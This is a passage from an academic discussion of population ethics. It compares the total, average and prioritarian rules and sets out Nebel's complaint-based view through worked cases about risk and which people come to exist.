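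The total and average rules both have consequences that many people reject. Under the total rule, 5,001 people with utility 0.01 are better than ten people with utility 5. Parfit called it repugnant that a large enough population with lives barely worth living outranks any population that lives well. Nebel (2017), in *Priority, Not Equality, for Possible People*, points out that prioritarians who add up a concave function of utility face an especially implausible version of this conclusion. With square roots, 224 people at 0.01 outrank the ten people at 5, although their utilities add up to only 2.24. Under the average rule, it is bad to add someone with a good life who is slightly less happy than everyone else, and if ten people live in misery at −5, it is good to add ten more at −4.

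A veil of ignorance does not settle whether S or L is better, because the ranking depends on whether the observer is certain to exist. An observer who is certain to be one of the people who exist expects a utility of 5 under S and 3 under L, and so ranks them by average utility. Suppose instead that the observer has an equal chance of being any of twenty possible people, only ten of whom exist under S. This observer has to put a value on never existing. If that value is 0, S is worth 2.5 and L is worth 3, which is the ranking by total utility.

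### People who might never exist

A person who never exists differs from a state with probability zero. A chooser can say what would happen in such a state and gives it no weight, but a person who never exists has no level of well-being, so their place in the table is blank. Writing 0 there would halve the average under S. The planner's list of people can also depend on the policy, while the chooser's list of states is the same for every gamble.

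In Nebel's main case, one person will exist whatever we do, but who that person is can vary. There are two equally likely states. A safe option gives that person a well-being of 49 in either state, and a risky one gives 0 in the first state and 100 in the second. The table shows three versions of the case.

| Version | Safe, state 1 | Safe, state 2 | Risky, state 1 | Risky, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
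| Same person | Ann 49 | Ann 49 | Ann 0 | Ann 100 |
| The state decides who exists | Ann 49 | Bob 49 | Ann 0 | Bob 100 |
| The choice also decides | Ann 49 | Bob 49 | Bob 0 | Ann 100 |

Total and average utility agree because only one person exists in each outcome, and both favour the risky option in all three versions, by 50 to 49. A prioritarian who takes the square root of utility favours the safe option in all three, by 7 to 5. Nebel thinks the versions differ because, as in Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey's example of Albert, we can justify the risk to Ann if the possible gain is also hers, but not if it is Bob's.

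Nebel explains the difference in terms of people's complaints. A person has a complaint if another choice would have left them better off and our choice did not maximize their expected well-being, counting only the states in which they exist. The complaint is stronger the more they lost and the worse off they are. On this view, we should pick the option with the weakest expected complaints or, if nobody has any, the option that is best overall.

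In the second version, Ann can complain that the risky option leaves her with 0 instead of 49, and Bob can complain that the safe option leaves him with 49 instead of 100. Bob's loss is slightly larger, but Ann's complaint is stronger because she would be so much worse off, so we should choose the safe option. In the third version, nobody can complain about either option, because whoever exists in a given state would not have existed in that state under the other option. So we should choose the risky option, which has the higher expected well-being.

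#### A rival explanation

Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey proposed a different account, which gives weight both to a person's final well-being and to the well-being the person could expect if they existed. Increases in the second count for less the higher it already is. Nebel tests this account with a case in which a doctor's patient may have a rare condition. If the doctor does nothing, the patient will have one child, Cat, with a well-being of 1 if the condition is present, and a different child, Dan, with a well-being of 81 if it is absent. The doctor can instead ensure that Cat is born either way, with a well-being of 0 if the condition is present and 80 if it is absent.

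Suppose the chance of the condition is 0.55, and a child's score is final well-being plus the square root of expected well-being. Doing nothing scores 1 + 1 = 2 or 81 + 9 = 90, an average of 41.6. Intervening gives Cat an expected well-being of 36, so it scores 0 + 6 = 6 or 80 + 6 = 86, an average of 42. By this measure the doctor should intervene, even though the child who is born will be worse off than the child who would otherwise have been born, whether or not the patient has the condition. Nebel finds this unacceptable, and it is hard to disagree. If Cat's life goes badly, the score still counts it as better because it had a good chance of going well.

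Nebel's own view has gaps. It gives no reason to help people who end up badly off unless doing so raises someone's expected well-being. As stated, it also implies that a person whose life is not worth living has no complaint if they would otherwise not have existed, though Nebel mentions that one could add such complaints.

The view also settles the choice between S and L in only some cases. Suppose the ten people under S would also exist under L, with 3 each instead of 5, alongside ten others. The first ten can complain about L, and nobody can complain about S, because the extra people would not exist under S. So we should choose S. But if S and L would contain entirely different people, nobody can complain about either, and the choice depends on which is better overall. Nebel assumes for simplicity that a prospect is better if both its total and its average are higher, but this does not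 rank S against L.
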